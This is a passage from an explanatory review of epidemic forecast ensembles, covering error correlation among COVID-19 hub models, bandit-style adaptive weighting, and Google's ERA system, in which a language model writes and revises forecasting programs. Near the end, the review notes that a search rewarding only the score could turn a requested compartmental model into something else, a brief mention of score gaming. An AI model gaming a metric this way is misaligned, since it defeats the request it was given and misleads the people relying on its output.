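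The variance formula shows how much such shared errors matter. For N unbiased models with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair, an equal average has variance:

$$V=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the part of the error that the models don't share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, averaging five models reduces the typical error by 18% compared with a single model, 28 models by 22%, and an unlimited number by 23%.

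That correlation is realistic. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of selected COVID-19 case models from the US hub. When they sorted the models into four groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.91. The hub had dozens of entries but only a few substantially different forecasts. For COVID-19 deaths, the ensemble's average error was only 1% lower than the best single model's.

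If 28 models had independent errors and each was only 5% better than the baseline, their average would have about 18% of the baseline's error. Averaging would divide the variance by 28, and so the error by √28, or about 5.3. Dudley and Eisenberg mistakenly calculate 3%, as if averaging divided the error itself by 28. Even 18% would be far better than the real ensemble's 66%.

The corrected formula fits the hub's record fairly well. The median model for deaths had 87% of the baseline's error. For 28 such models to produce an ensemble with 66% of the baseline's error, the correlation would have to be about 0.56, close to the value that Dudley and Eisenberg measured for cases. This is only a rough check because the real models were not equally good and some were biased.

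Dudley and Eisenberg propose that hubs report how much each model improves the ensemble, and that developers train models to avoid the ensemble's existing errors. Hubs could also average similar models first, so that ten near-copies would not outweigh one different model. These ideas are sensible, but the paper does not test them, and correlations estimated from a few seasons are as unreliable as any other basis for weights. Dudley and Eisenberg also have an interest in the question, since they helped develop Mantis and recommend networks trained on simulations as a source of variety.

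Different types of models can still make correlated errors. Compartmental and statistical models that start from the same delayed hospital reports will both miss a surge that has not yet reached those reports. The hub figures do not separate the correlation caused by shared data from that caused by similar methods, so it is unclear how much an ensemble would gain from a better balance of the two types.

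### Weights that change during an epidemic

*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ensemble could learn its weights during an epidemic. The ensemble combined an SIR and an SEIR model with four growth curves and four standard time-series methods, and forecast daily US COVID-19 cases during three waves in 2020 and 2021.

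Their weighting rules come from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might be better. Similarly, the rules shift weight towards models with low recent errors but let the others gain it back later, so a model that does badly while cases are rising can recover its weight when they fall.

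Karami and colleagues forecast 5 and 10 days ahead using the last 10 days of data, and 10 and 30 days ahead using a record that grew from 30 to 80 days. Three versions of the adaptive ensemble had the lowest average WIS. They improved the forecast ranges more clearly than the central forecasts, but the 95% intervals still contained the outcome less than 95% of the time. Ensembles with equal weights, or with fixed weights based on each model's WIS, remained competitive in several tests.

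The gain from adaptive weights is therefore modest, and two features of the study make it uncertain. Karami and colleagues used final, corrected case counts, but an adaptive rule relies most on recent counts, which are also the ones health departments revise most. They also based the weights on errors in the same period the models were fitted to, which can favour a flexible model that fits the recent past closely but forecasts badly.

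The study also provides little evidence about long horizons, since its longest forecasts only just exceed four weeks. An adaptive rule inevitably lags at long range, because a forecaster has to wait eight weeks to score an eight-week forecast, and by then the epidemic may be in a different phase.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) can combine two forecasting methods into a single program. A large language model writes a program, ERA scores its forecasts on past data, and the language model revises the program to improve the score. A search procedure chooses which version to revise next. It favours high-scoring versions but gives a bonus to those it has rarely revised, so it can return to an earlier version when a series of changes stops improving the score.

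In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. ERA searched through 2,000 programs in each run, using the previous six weeks to choose one for each forecasting period. Its forecasts for the current week and the next three had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble.

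The test was retrospective and used the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the hub's teams had only the provisional figures available each week. To examine how much this difference mattered, Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the last available count was later revised and compared ERA's WIS with the ensemble's in each group.

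| Later revision of the last count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where the data were hardly revised. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of ERA's total advantage. One date during the Christmas holidays, when reporting is especially unreliable, accounted for 28%.

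Bracher and Funk conclude that the revisions explain nearly all of the improvement. They did not rerun ERA on the original data, and the 8% advantage in the second group could include a small real gain. Still, the overall pattern is hard to explain otherwise. Matching the ensemble would still be a good result for automatically written programs.

#### Recombining two methods

Aygün and colleagues also had ERA write its own versions of eight models from the hub, using only the short descriptions their teams had published. Six of the eight versions did better than the originals, although these comparisons also used the revised data. A language model then compared the programs in pairs, and ERA searched for a new program that combined the best parts of the two programs in a pair.

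Of 26 such hybrids, 11 had a lower WIS than both of their parents. One of the most successful pairings joined CEPH-Rtrend_covid, which estimates the reproduction number from a transmission equation, with UMass-ar6_pooled, an autoregression that uses the last six values and shares its coefficients across all states. Its transmission part uses a renewal equation instead of compartments:

$$I_t=R_t\sum_{k\ge 1} g_k\,I_{t-k}$$

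Here, I is the number of new infections, R_t is the current reproduction number, and g_k is the share of transmission that happens k days after a person is infected. Another successful ensemble combined a gradient-boosting model with the average of past seasons.

ERA wrote each of these as a single new program that uses ideas from both parents, whereas an ensemble in the usual sense runs both parents and averages their forecasts. The programs also differ from most earlier hybrids because nobody specified in advance how the equations and the statistical part should fit together.

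The evidence that recombination helps is weak. The comparison covered only three forecast dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025, well after the winter peak. If each hybrid were exactly as good as its parents, about a third of them, or eight or nine of the 26, would beat both by luck, only slightly fewer than the eleven that did. The hybrids also benefited from a further search that started from what ERA had learned from the parents. Aygün and colleagues did not compare the hybrids with a plain average of the two parents' forecasts, which might have beaten both parents just as often.

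The search itself seems to help. In a separate influenza test with five language models, searching through 128 programs always gave a better validation score than taking the best of 1,000 independent attempts.

#### The live season

Google's live forecasts for 2025–26 are much stronger evidence, because revised data could not give them an advantage. The company entered FluSight in November 2025, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists its Google_SAI-FluEns forecast among the 37 eligible for that week's ensemble. Google also joined the national hubs for COVID-19 and RSV.

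Martinson, Brenner and colleagues report that Google's forecasts consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles for all three diseases (*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, 2026). Dorfman and Brenner report that these forecasts had the best average accuracy of any entry for each disease up to that May (*Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, 2026). CDC published its official influenza results on 30 September (*FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation*, 2026). Shamsi, writing for Google, says CDC found Google's model the best at forecasting influenza admissions (*Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, 2026).

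The official influenza ranking is useful because the public leaderboards were not fully independent. Google Research (2026) discloses that Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a consultant on the project. Reich also co-wrote the paper with Martinson. Bracher and Funk, who had rejected the retrospective claim, call the live results convincing.

The live system averaged several AI-written programs that used different methods, instead of choosing one program each week as the system in the original study did. Martinson and colleagues also used an automated judge to check that programs followed the scientific theory they were meant to implement. Without such a check, a search that rewards only the score could turn a requested compartmental model into something else.

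Google's success is good evidence for combining varied models in the first few weeks, but the overall rankings do not separate the effect of averaging from the quality of the individual programs, or show how much the transmission equations contributed.
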